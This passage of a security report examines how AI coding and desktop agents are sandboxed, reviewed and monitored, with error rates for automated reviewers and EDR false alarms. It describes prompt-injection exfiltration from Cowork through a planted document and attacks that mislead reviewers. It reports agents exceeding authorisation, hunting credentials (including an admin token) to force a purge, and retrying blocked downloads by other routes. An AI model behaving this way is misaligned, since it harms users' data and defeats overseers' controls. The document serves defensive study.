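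Anthropic says that moving the loop had minimal impact on security, because the virtual machine still limits the files and network that the agent's code can reach. That is true for code, but according to Anthropic's support pages, file reading and writing, web fetches and local plugin connectors now also run directly on the device, under a permission system in the application. For these actions, Anthropic's own software enforces the folder rules, which the hypervisor did before. In its account of its products, Anthropic warns that the parts a company builds itself are usually the weakest, and reports that its own failures occurred in those parts while the standard hypervisors held. By that reasoning, the move weakened security more than "minimal" implies, although it may still have been worth it for a product that office workers can rely on.

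The virtual machine can fail, too. Techzine's *Claude Cowork escapes from virtual machine* reports that a security firm, Accomplish AI, used a Linux flaw to get out of it and change files elsewhere on the Mac.

The agent can still do damage inside the shared folder, though the user can limit this by making the folder read-only or choosing the no-delete setting. Administrators can restrict which folders employees may share. When Cowork encounters a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location, it has to find the real destination before deciding whether to allow access. Otherwise, a link inside the permitted folder could lead the agent to the payroll files.

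### Should isolation depend on who is using the agent?

Anthropic explains the difference between the two products by who uses them. A developer can generally read a shell command and judge whether to let it run outside the sandbox. An office worker shouldn't have to judge something like `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file ending in `.tmp` in the current folder and its subfolders. Anthropic argues that if the typical user lacks the expertise to approve exceptions, administrators should set a boundary that is always on and allows none. It considers slowing experts down too much and trusting everyone else too much to be equally real failures.

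The argument is convincing for office workers. When someone can't tell what they are approving, their approval adds no protection and may leave them responsible for the result.

Developers' ability to read commands is a weak reason to give their agents a lighter sandbox. `npm install` is usually harmless, but even an expert can't tell from the command what the installation scripts will do. Working at an AI company didn't stop an Anthropic employee from pasting in a hostile prompt during the company's own phishing exercise. Developers also tend to have more valuable credentials on their machines than office staff do, so a mistaken approval can do more damage. NVIDIA recommends virtual machines for coding agents, with no exception for users who can read the commands, because agents run arbitrary code by design and that code could attack a shared kernel.

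A better rule would be based on both how well the user can judge a command and what the agent could reach if the user is wrong. Seatbelt may be enough for a developer working on a public website with no production keys, but the same developer probably needs a separate machine when working on the payment system.

### NVIDIA's three mandatory controls

NVIDIA's red team considers three limits mandatory for a coding agent, whatever kind of sandbox enforces them. The team explains the purpose of each limit and bases all three on its own experience, but it doesn't publish measurements of how many attacks each one stops.

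Egress control limits where a sandboxed agent can send data over the network. Without it, a hijacked agent can send source code and keys to an attacker, or open a connection that lets the attacker run commands on the laptop. NVIDIA recommends allowing a short list of destinations, asking the user to approve any others, and blocking a company-wide list that employees can't override. It also recommends limiting which servers the agent can use to look up website names, because a program can hide data in the name it looks up, and whoever runs the server for that name receives the data even if the program never connects to it directly.

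Allowlists are hard to apply to package installation, because the agent needs access to a registry where anyone can publish. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says this is where most allowlists fail unnoticed. He suggests pointing agents at an internal copy of the registry, where the company can hold back new releases until someone has reviewed them.

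The second mandatory control blocks the agent from writing outside the workspace, the folder it is working on. Without this control, the agent could write a file that does harm later, when the developer's own programs use it outside the sandbox. For example, an attacker could have the agent add commands to the terminal's startup file, which runs each time the developer opens a terminal. The attacker could also change git's settings to redirect data, or plant a fake copy of Python where the computer will find it before the real one.

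The third blocks writing to the agent's configuration files, even inside the workspace. An agent needs to edit the project freely, but the project may contain hooks, connector settings and standing instructions. The AGENTS.md attack that NVIDIA demonstrated relied on writing to such a file. NVIDIA wants the agent to be unable to change these files even with the user's approval, so that a person has to edit them directly.

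NVIDIA recommends blocking reads outside the workspace but doesn't include this in its mandatory list, presumably because an agent that reads a key can do little harm if it can't send the key anywhere. This works only while the other limits hold. Anthropic's documentation explains that file and network limits depend on each other, because an agent with an open network can send out any key it reads, and an agent that can write anywhere can alter the system to get itself a network connection. Egress control must also allow traffic to the company that runs the model, and the assistant in NordLayer's first case exposed production passwords through that route.

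NVIDIA's other recommendations mostly address what these controls leave exposed. It recommends that the sandbox cover hooks, connectors and the code editor itself, as well as shell commands. It also recommends wiping or rebuilding the sandbox regularly, since one that runs for months collects old keys and code from earlier projects. Finally, it advises requiring a new approval each time an action crosses the boundary, because an attacker can later exploit a permission the user gave for a good reason.

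Claude Code's sandbox only partly meets the second and third controls, even for shell commands. It blocks writes outside the project and to Claude Code's settings, hooks and connector list, but Anthropic's list of protected project files omits CLAUDE.md, which holds the agent's standing instructions. Unless someone has turned retries off, the user can also approve running a blocked command outside the sandbox, where neither limit applies. NVIDIA's third control rules out that kind of approval for configuration files. Claude Code also asks for approval less often than NVIDIA recommends. Once a developer allows a website, the agent can reach it for the rest of the session, and in later sessions too if the developer chooses "don't ask again". NVIDIA's rule would produce more prompts, which people would read less carefully, so it makes sense only if the sandbox already permits nearly everything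 the agent normally needs.

### Using a secret without seeing it

Some tasks need a password or key. If the charting library is private, npm has to send the registry a token to prove that the developer may download it. If the token is in an environment variable, every installation script can read it. Removing the token would protect it, but then the installation would fail.

A credential proxy solves this by keeping the token outside the sandbox and adding it to requests on their way out. Claude Code can do this through a setting that Anthropic calls masking. When the command starts, its environment contains a meaningless placeholder where the token would be. npm puts the placeholder in its request to the registry and sends the request to the proxy. The proxy checks that the request is going to a site approved for this token, replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request.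 The registry receives a normal request and returns the library. If an installation script sends the placeholder to an attacker, the attacker can't use it.

The proxy has to read the request to make the substitution. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so the administrator must turn on an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt it. Each request to Amazon's cloud service carries a signature calculated from the secret key and the request's contents, so the proxy has to recalculate the signature with the real key rather than just swap the key in.

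Other products also keep the user's credentials outside the sandbox. SideKernel keeps Claude's login on the Mac and adds it to requests from the virtual machine. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, a proxy holds the developer's GitHub token and gives the agent a more limited credential for the repository.

The agent can't leak a token it never sees, but it can still use the token through the proxy. Suppose the npm token also allows publishing, and a poisoned file tells the agent to publish a malicious version of the company's own library. The agent sends the request with the placeholder, and the proxy adds the real token. Thakker calls a proxy that attaches credentials to any request a "confused deputy".

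The proxy therefore needs limits on where it sends a credential and what that credential can be used for. If the developer doesn't say which sites may receive a masked token, Claude Code's proxy will add it to requests for every site on the allowlist. A script could then send the placeholder to an allowed site the token wasn't meant for, and the proxy would send the real token there. Restricting the token's permissions also helps, since a token that can only download packages can't be used to publish them. Where a service offers only keys with full access, the proxy could refuse certain requests. Sandlock's proxy can already allow or block web requests by type and address, which would be enough to permit downloads and refuse uploads.

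Thakker also recommends issuing credentials that expire quickly, so that a leaked copy soon stops working. This fails if the agent's environment also contains a refresh token, which can be exchanged for new credentials long after the first has expired. And he wants the proxy to identify each agent separately. If twenty agents share one credential, the registry's records can't show which of them published the malicious library.

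## Which losses can a working sandbox not prevent?

A company can lose data even when the sandbox enforces all its rules, because the agent needs some access to do its work. It has to contact some websites and change some files. Part of the agent program has to run outside the sandbox, and users have to approve exceptions when a limit blocks legitimate work. A stronger virtual machine doesn't remove any of these risks.

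### Files that leave through an approved service

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, the security company PromptArmor showed in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* how a document could make Cowork give away a user's files. In the demonstration, a user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property records, uploaded a document containing hidden instructions, and asked for an analysis. The instructions told Claude to upload a file from the folder to Anthropic's own file service, using the attacker's key. Cowork uploaded a loan estimate with financial figures and partial social security numbers to the attacker's Anthropic account without asking the user for approval.

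The virtual machine worked as intended throughout. It blocked nearly every outside website, but Anthropic's service was on the allowlist because Cowork can't work without it. The proxy let the request through because it was going to an approved destination.

PromptArmor ran this demonstration on a Claude Haiku model, then got the more resistant Opus 4.5 to leak customer records in a different scenario. It gives no success rate for either. It also says that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the underlying flaw in Claude's chat service, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it. Anthropic had warned Cowork's users to watch for suspicious actions. Simon Willison thought this advice was unfair to people who don't program. This case supports him, because to spot the attack a user would have had to expand a "Running command" box and understand the request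 inside it.

Anthropic says it used to think of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now thinks of each entry as granting a capability. Its service answers prompts and also stores files for anyone with an account, so allowing access for prompts also allowed file uploads. The same is true of most useful websites. A company might allow GitHub so that agents can download code, but people can also publish code there, and the Nx attackers used it to publish what they had stolen.

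To fix the flaw, Anthropic added a second proxy inside the virtual machine to inspect traffic to its service. The proxy passes only requests that carry the token Cowork issued for that session, so it rejects requests with an attacker's key. It also closes an indirect route by blocking headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something themselves. The check has to happen on the user's machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a request from Cowork from any other customer's. Apostol (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that the company was rolling out a change to the virtual machine by January 16.

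The token check fixed the problem PromptArmor had found, but this was unusually easy because Anthropic runs both the agent and the service. For every other site on the allowlist, an employer would need a proxy that can decrypt the traffic and tell the company's own account from a stranger's. Many allowlists are much coarser, and even OpenAI (2026) allows whole domains in its own settings for Codex. The token check also doesn't stop a dishonest employee. In DTEX's test, the archive went to Anthropic's file service from the employee's own session, and the proxy is supposed to accept requests from that session.

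An allowlist of website names can also fail because whoever controls a name can change which computer it points to, so an approved name could later lead to a machine inside the company's network. Codex looks up each name and blocks those that lead to private addresses, but OpenAI describes this check as best-effort and recommends adding network controls outside Codex if malicious redirection is a concern.

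### Damage to the data the task requires

An agent that updates customer records needs permission to change them. A sandbox can block the agent's access to payroll, but it can't check whether a phone number the agent enters is correct.

The main remedy for damage to ordinary files is to restore an earlier version. OpenAI recommends that developers commit their work often (save a version in git), so they can undo an agent's changes in small steps. When a folder has no version control, Codex recommends starting in read-only mode. By default, it also makes the project's git folder read-only to sandboxed commands, since a command that wiped the project could otherwise wipe the saved versions too. Developers still can't recover work they haven't committed, and restoring a saved version doesn't undo a theft.

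Business systems are harder to protect because the laptop's sandbox doesn't control the servers they run on. When an agent changes a sales record through a hosted connector, for example, the change happens on the sales software vendor's servers, so the employer has to limit the connector instead. Anthropic points out that a company can deploy an agent much more widely if the agent can only read a database than if it can write to the live one.

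Codex always requires approval for an action that a connector marks as destructive, even if the connector also marks it as read-only. But this rule doesn't apply to a delete function that the connector's maker left unmarked, whether by mistake or deliberately.

The check is more reliable in the business system itself. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested coding agents on a simulated service behind a gate that refused destructive requests. The gate refused requests in 5 of 90 steps. In one of these, OpenCode, running a DeepSeek model, tried to clear a calendar lock with an administrative purge command. It tried every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file, and the gate refused it seven times. A check that looked only at credentials might well have accepted the administrator's token.

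With no gate and a neutral instruction file, agents went beyond what they were allowed to do in 4 of 60 runs. The paper's analysis was inconclusive on every comparison, so it doesn't show how much difference a gate makes in general. The calendar case is still a good argument for having one, because the agent had already found a way around the usual protection.

A gate that blocks dangerous types of request can't prevent every loss, because some jobs require those requests. A company that has to delete customers' data when they ask can't block all deletions. It could cap how many records one session may delete, which would limit the loss from a mistake without preventing the mistake. The gate also wouldn't stop an agent from entering the wrong discount on 200 contracts, because each change is a normal update.

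### Project settings that load too early

Part of an agent program has to run outside the sandbox, if only to create it. The Claude Code flaws described earlier were in this part, and they let a stranger's project run a hook before the user had trusted the project's folder.

In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), of the security company Check Point, reported two ways besides the hooks that a project's settings could harm a developer who merely opened the project. The settings could override the prompt that normally appears before Claude Code starts a connector. They could also redirect Claude Code's traffic, including the developer's Anthropic key, to an attacker's server. Because Anthropic ties shared files to a team's workspace rather than to one person's key, a stolen key could expose colleagues' files as well.

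Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it reads those settings, and Check Point says the tool also holds back traffic to Anthropic's service until then. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its settings like a request from the internet, even though both actions feel local.

This leaves the decision with the user, who may have little basis for making it. Someone who has just downloaded a project to review it will probably say yes, and any hooks in it then run outside the sandbox with that person's full access. Anthropic doesn't let projects make some choices. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's settings can't turn on the mode that skips approvals or the one that hands them to an automated reviewer. Where possible, blocking a setting this way is better than asking the user, because it doesn't depend on their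 answer.

A flaw in the sandbox software or the kernel can also let code escape, so administrators need to install security updates promptly.

### Does a 93% approval rate mean that people aren't reading?

When Claude Code relied on approval prompts, users accepted about 93% of them. Anthropic says approval fatigue appeared within weeks of launch. The company first responded with the sandbox, which cut prompts by 84%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later approval rate of 97%.

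A high approval rate alone is poor evidence that users are careless. Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 requests are harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of the requests, almost as many as someone who approved everything without reading it. Users who approve 93% would be refusing 70 requests, at least 65 of them harmless, perhaps because they wanted the work done differently. OpenAI counts it as a success that the automated reviewer in Codex approves about 99% of the requests it sees.

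Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission requests. It takes this as a sign that users think harder about plans. That may be right, but people also have many reasons to reject a plan, such as disliking the design, that don't apply to a request to run the tests.

A better test is to show people a request that is known to be dangerous. Anthropic had a research vendor run this test with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

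The testers weren't working on their own code and had less to lose than an employee with production access, so 13.6% may be too low for a real office. Some of the fall over the session may have occurred because hurried testers reached their fiftieth prompt sooner. But the result is much stronger evidence than the 93% figure, because everyone who approved the command made a mistake.

Experienced users have partly moved away from checking each step. They let Claude Code act without approval about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often while it works. This is a sensible way to supervise file edits, which the user can reverse, but a bad way to supervise an upload, which may finish before anyone notices. Anthropic adds that drift gets harder to spot as agents write longer commands and people run several agents at once.

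Many users have gone further and stopped the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code terminal users had written a rule that automatically allowed certain shell commands. Many of these rules cover everything that starts with `python`, which in practice allows almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals bypassed entirely. These figures are stronger evidence than the approval rate that users aren't reviewing commands, because someone who clicks "yes" may have read the request.

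### How automated reviewers work

Both Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a second model that approves or refuses actions in the user's place. They put it at different points.

Claude Code's version is auto mode. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files, and edit files inside the project, without review. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier. It first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, and is tuned to block when in doubt. If the first decision is to block, the classifier reasons through the case before making a final decision.

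The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't use them to influence the classifier, and the contents of files and web pages, so text planted there can't influence it either. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a job the agent looked up from one it guessed. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

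OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes Codex's reviewer as a separate agent that handles only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, mainly requests to leave the sandbox. It sees more than Anthropic's classifier does, including the results of earlier tool calls. This helps it judge whether an action makes sense but also exposes it to planted text. In tests, OpenAI found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

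*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 would have prompted a person for approval, but they went to an automatic reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

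This design makes the sandbox's settings more important, because the reviewer never examines actions that the settings permit. If the sandbox allows a command to overwrite the only copy of a report, the command runs without review.

### What the error rates mean for 1,000 actions

Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had overreached, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as authorising the action. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting its history. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff.

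Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions that go to the classifier, and 5 of them overreach. The expected results are

missed: 5 × 0.17 = 0.85

wrongly blocked: 995 × 0.004 ≈ 4

The classifier would also catch about four real problems, so roughly half of its blocks would be false alarms. That is tolerable, because after a false alarm the agent usually just has to try once more. The expected 0.85 misses are more worrying than they look, because if misses are independent, the chance that at least one of the five real problems gets through is 1 − 0.83⁵, or about 61%.

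The five are invented, and the 17% is uncertain. With only 52 cases, sampling error alone would allow a true rate from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also picked cases that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged later, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer in OpenAI's Codex refused 90.3% of overreaching actions and missed about 10%. Their cases were synthetic, while Anthropic's were real, so the two figures don't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better.

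### Tests by outsiders

The first independent test of auto mode gave much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but left the exact target, the scope or the level of risk unclear. In response, the agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

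Part of the reason was that 36.8% of all actions were edits inside the project, which the classifier doesn't check. When the expected command-line tool wasn't available, agents often achieved the same effect by editing a file. But even among the 160 actions the classifier checked, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. At those rates, the 1,000 actions above would produce about 3.5 misses and more than 300 false alarms.

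Ji and colleagues say their figures don't contradict Anthropic's, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. Most office requests are presumably clearer, but employees do write vague ones. Anthropic attributes its own misses to the classifier misjudging what the user agreed to.

Anthropic has changed the classifier since that test. Some of the changes followed a two-week exercise in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The table shows how much the miss rate depends on what the testers count as dangerous.

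| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: real overreach by Claude | 17% |
| Anthropic: synthetic exfiltration attempts | 5.7% |
| Anthropic: the dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 11% |
| Apollo Research for Anthropic: synthetic attacks, before and after changes | 12%, then 7% |
| Ji and colleagues: ambiguous requests, all actions | 81% |
| Ji and colleagues: ambiguous requests, only actions the classifier judged | 70.3% |

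Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test planted instructions, using 72 scenarios with ten attempts at each. No attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with approvals bypassed, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. The test is more informative about Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that in August 2026 Rehberger reported an attack that was not among the 72 scenarios and worked against Opus 5 in auto mode in most of a handful of runs.

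### Harm that doesn't appear in the command

A reviewer that reads commands can also fail because a harmful command looks harmless. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, which developers use to remove files left over from building a program. What it deletes depends on a file called the Makefile, so the same command can remove only the leftovers in one project and the source code and its git history in another.

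An alternative called Caper runs the command first and checks its effects afterwards. It saves a snapshot of the container, runs the command with the network off, and records which files changed and which connections the command attempted. A model then compares these effects with the user's request. If the model approves them, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

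To test this, the researchers built 102 tasks in which a tool with an ordinary name secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file, and paired each with a harmless version that used the same request and command. With auto mode's classifier in Claude Code, 62.7% of the harmful tasks ended in damage. With Caper in its place, the figure was 6.9%, and Caper wrongly blocked 2% of the harmless versions. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the rates were 14.8% and 10%. The researchers were testing their own product, and they ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's, so the 62.7% may not match what a customer would see. But whichever model it runs on, a classifier given only `make clean` cannot distinguish the harmful project from the harmless one, which explains the gap.

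Caper can't undo anything that happens outside the container. If a command deletes a record through a connector or sends an email, restoring the snapshot doesn't reverse either action. Caper therefore needs the network turned off, or a stand-in that returns dummy replies. A malicious tool could also detect the test environment and do nothing harmful until the real run. Neither set of tasks included such a tool.

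### When the user is the one asking

Automated reviewers judge an action largely by whether the user wanted it, so they are a weak defence against the user. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much freedom agent defences leave open, tested this by accident. It normally put the action under test in the agent's standing instructions. When it put the same instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call. The phished employee's prompt also arrived as a user message, as a dishonest employee's would.

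Anthropic says the classifier now treats some actions, such as sending code or secrets outside, as ones it should never approve, and administrators can add others. But it also says that someone who needs to take such an action can leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Honest developers occasionally need that option, but a thief can also use it unless something other than the classifier blocks the transfer.

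Anthropic describes auto mode as a layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one. But according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, new terminal sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, while the sandbox stays off until somebody turns it on. A developer who keeps the default settings therefore gets auto mode's reviewer without a sandbox.

When an employer has too many requests to review, OpenAI advises adjusting the sandbox so that routine work fits inside it, rather than teaching the reviewer to approve more. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Reducing routine requests helps with this, because a person who sees three requests a day is more likely to read them than one who sees 300. But even early in a session, Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands they saw, so fewer prompts won't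 be enough unless the people reviewing them know what to look for.

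## Can monitoring tell an agent's normal work from an insider's theft?

When data leaves through an approved website, or the employee asks the agent to send it, the sandbox and the automated reviewer may both allow the transfer, and the employer then has to notice the theft. Monitoring software can often show that an agent copied files, but it is much harder to show that the copying wasn't part of the job.

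### What four kinds of record contain

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is security software that records which programs ran on a computer, what started them, which files they changed and where they connected. It flags or blocks suspicious behaviour. According to Huntress' *What Endpoint Detection and Response (EDR) Looks Like Under the Hood*, it also keeps records of harmless events, because analysts need to know how a particular computer, user or program normally behaves.

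Data-loss prevention software checks for sensitive material leaving the company. A DTEX rule, for example, links reading a file to uploading it in Outlook, which helps analysts find the file's folder and sensitivity label. Cloud services such as SharePoint keep audit logs of which account opened or downloaded each item. An agent log records an agent's prompts, tool calls, approvals and results.

Suppose a sales manager asks a desktop agent to collect the renewal terms of her ten largest customers and email them to an outside address. The address might belong to a competitor or to the company's lawyer.

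| Record | What it would probably show | Question it answers best | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDR | The agent program started a script that read ten files and made an archive | What happened on the computer | Who wanted it, and why |
| Data-loss prevention | An email with contract terms went to an outside address | What left, and where it went | Whether she was allowed to send it |
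| Cloud audit log | Her account downloaded ten contracts | Which account touched the data | Whether she or the agent did it |
| Agent log | Her request, the agent's steps and any approvals | Who asked, and sometimes why | Anything she did without the agent |

OpenAI similarly says that traditional security logs mostly record what happened, and that defenders still have to work out why Codex acted or what the user intended. OpenAI has an interest in promoting the logs its own product exports, but the sales manager's case shows the same gap. The first three records could be identical whether she was stealing the terms or getting legal advice.

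### Why ordinary agents set off rules written for intruders

Many EDR rules look for behaviour instead of known malicious files, because intruders often work with stolen logins and the computer's own tools. According to a CrowdStrike report cited by The Hacker News, 82% of the security company's 2025 detections involved no malware. These rules work well when honest users rarely behave like intruders, but coding agents now behave that way fairly often.

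Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) examines seven days of data from June 2026, collected by the company's security software on customers' Windows computers. Sophos counted the machines on which a rule blocked something an agent had started. Rules against credential access (attempts to get at stored passwords and logins) made up 56.2% of the total, and rules against execution (suspicious ways of running code) made up another 28.8%.

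Most of the credential blocks came from rules protecting the data that browsers store. The most common rule, which accounted for 42.6% of the credential blocks, detects programs that use a Windows function to decrypt saved browser credentials. Windows lets a program do this if it runs under the right user's account, which an agent does. GStack, a popular set of add-on skills for coding agents, includes a browsing skill that decrypts this data so the agent can automate a browser session. Sophos detected the skill running under Claude Code and judged it almost certainly harmless, though a password thief would call the same function.

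Agents also write commands that resemble an attacker's. Sophos has a rule, more than five years old, that looks for a way of formatting text that attackers use to disguise commands in PowerShell, the Windows command language. Agents use similar formatting for harmless reasons, so Sophos has adjusted the rule.

An agent's persistence can also make it look like an attacker. In one case, Codex tried to download the Python installer from Python's official website using `certutil`, a Windows tool for managing certificates that can also fetch files. Sophos blocked it. Codex tried several variations over the next ten minutes, then switched to `bitsadmin`, another built-in tool, which Sophos also blocked. Attackers use both tools to download malware without installing a downloader of their own. Sophos points out that switching methods after a block used to be a sign of a live attacker rather than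 a simple script.

Some examples are harder to explain. Claude Code, running with approvals bypassed, closed a user's browser and ran a script called `decrypt_wp_pass.py` that accessed the browser's stored credentials. It also listed the logins held by Windows Credential Manager. Cursor, another coding agent, tried to add a script to the Windows startup folder, and Sophos couldn't confirm its purpose. Sophos doesn't claim that such actions are safe just because an agent took them.

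### What Sophos's week cannot show

The 56.2% is a share of the blocks, not of agents or their time, and it depends on which rules Sophos allows to block. Among matches to its silent rules, which record activity without stopping it, detection evasion made up 38.5%, communication resembling an attacker's remote control made up 34.0%, and credential access made up less than 10%.

Sophos has more than 625,000 customer organisations, according to its *AI Security 2026* (2026), but the June analysis doesn't give the number that used agents or the number of machines counted. Its customers may also differ from other firms in size and industry. The data leaves out Macs, which many developers use, and another vendor's rules would classify the same behaviour differently. If GStack was popular among Sophos's customers, that alone would raise the credential share.

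More importantly for an employer, the analysis doesn't give a false-alarm rate. Calculating one would require knowing how many machines ran agents without a block and which blocked actions were really harmless. Sophos mostly judged from context whether an action was harmless. It calls the analysis a "first-pass, short signal dump" and says the shift in customer data is not yet large.

### One theft among 10,000 machines

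A small rise in false alarms can make a good rule nearly useless, because theft is rare. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A company has 10,000 machines and one theft a day, and its rule catches 90% of thefts. On an average day the rule therefore produces 0.9 real alerts. The share of alerts that are real is

real alerts / (real alerts + false alarms)

If the rule wrongly flags 0.1% of the other machines each day, it produces about 10 false alarms:

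0.9 / (0.9 + 10) ≈ 8%

Now the company gives its staff agents, and the rule wrongly flags 2% of machines a day, or about 200:

0.9 / (0.9 + 200) ≈ 0.4%

The rule is just as good at catching thefts as before. But if each alert takes 15 minutes to investigate, the daily work rises from under three hours to about 50 hours. Analysts would have to skip most alerts or close them after a glance, so they would probably miss the theft.

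Catching every theft would raise the share of alerts that are real only to 0.5%. One theft a day is a lot for a company of this size. With one a month, about one alert in 6,700 would be real.

Combining signals helps more. Suppose the company investigates an alert only if the same machine also sends data to an unfamiliar destination, which happens in 80% of the thefts the rule catches but only 1% of the false alarms. The false alarms fall from 200 to 2, and about 26% of the remaining alerts are real, but the company catches 72% of thefts instead of 90%.

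Agents also make this remedy less effective, because one ordinary task may involve reading a credential, downloading a tool and contacting a new website. If 20% of the false alarms also involved an unfamiliar upload, under 2% of alerts would be real.

### Silencing alerts from known agents

The obvious way to reduce false alarms is to tell the monitoring software which programs are agents. The Hacker News suggests adjusting execution rules according to the program that started the activity, the folder it works in, or the reputation of the site it downloads from. It would not relax credential rules, because an agent shouldn't be able to use every stored login just because it runs under a trusted user. This distinction is sensible because wrongly allowing a password theft could expose the company's servers, while blocking a Python download wastes only a few minutes.

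Exempting everything that starts under `claude.exe` would be a mistake, because the exemption would also cover theft. A dishonest employee could use Claude to steal, and so could an outsider who had injected instructions. Malware can also start Claude, as the Nx malware did.

Elastic, another security software company, describes a case from July 2026 that shows how hard these alerts are to judge. On a developer's Mac, shells started by Claude Code logged in to a web address on a free tunnel service, which makes a program on a laptop reachable at a public address. They sent the password in a command and retrieved spending figures. The session then opened a second tunnel through Cloudflare and installed background programs that would restart the tunnels after a reboot. Some status messages were in Russian, and the session had used a setting that reduces approval prompts.

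This activity could be an intruder opening a way into the laptop, or a developer who wanted to check an advertising dashboard from somewhere else and had asked Claude to keep the link running. Elastic doesn't choose between the two explanations. It recommends that analysts keep such alerts prominent, reconstruct the whole session and record both explanations if the evidence supports both.

Even if the harmless explanation is correct, the developer had put an internal application on the public internet. The company would want to know about that, so the alert was not entirely a false alarm.

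### How Codex's chat history helped in a real break-in

Huntress, which monitors computers for other companies, had access to the user's prompts in a similar investigation. Its *Codex Red* describes a technology company's Linux machine in March and April 2026. The user was building two web applications with Codex and complained to it that the computer's fans were loud. Slowing the processor, as Codex suggested, quieted the fans, but the hidden program causing the noise kept mining cryptocurrency for an intruder.

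The user installed Huntress's software a few hours later, and it flagged both the mining program and Codex. One of Codex's commands had checked whether a web application on the same machine was responding, and an intruder might run the same check to look for services to attack. At least two groups of intruders were stealing credentials while the user asked Codex to find and remove the intruders, so the suspicious commands came from both the attackers and the agent trying to stop them.

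Huntress's analysts distinguished legitimate commands from malicious ones by reading Codex's chat and session logs. The prompts and their timestamps showed that a legitimate user had been developing applications and later responding to the break-in. EDR had recorded the commands, but without the logs the analysts would have had much less evidence of who was behind them.

The logs were on the compromised machine, which is a weakness because, as Huntress notes, attackers increasingly clear logs when they finish. A company that wants to rely on an agent log should send a copy somewhere that neither the employee nor an intruder on the laptop can change.

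### Why a virtual machine hides activity from EDR

Isolating an agent more strongly can make it harder to monitor. EDR normally runs on the employee's computer and gets its information from that computer's operating system. Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine with a separate Linux kernel, so a command started there doesn't appear as a new process on the Mac or Windows host. Anthropic says the host's EDR can detect only the hypervisor process and cannot inspect what runs inside it.

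Moving Cowork's agent loop onto the host should have made some activity visible to the employer's EDR again, such as file reads and writes by the Claude application, but code still runs in the virtual machine, where EDR can't observe it. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says that sessions now run on Anthropic's servers by default, with local sessions remaining for existing desktop installations. The employer's EDR can't observe the cloud sessions either. Anthropic advises companies that depend on EDR for compliance to consider this before adopting Cowork.

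At first, companies had few other ways to see what EDR missed. An earlier version of the Anthropic help page said that Cowork's activity didn't appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records of how their staff use Claude. Administrators could export event logs after the fact, but Anthropic said this was "not the same as live monitoring". DTEX's agent archived and transferred files in 10 minutes, so a company that collected its logs every night could learn about such a transfer hours too late to stop it.

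Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* now describes how events can be streamed in real time, in a standard format, to a company's own security systems. This removes most of the delay, but only after an administrator sets up a destination for the events.

The stream still isn't equivalent to EDR. It includes prompts, model responses, tool calls, permission decisions and requests to the model, but no separate event for each program that a command starts. If the agent runs `npm install`, the stream can include that command but not what the installation scripts did. A company's security system can raise an alarm about an event in the stream, but a person or another system has to stop the agent. By contrast, Sophos's software blocked Codex's downloads as they happened.

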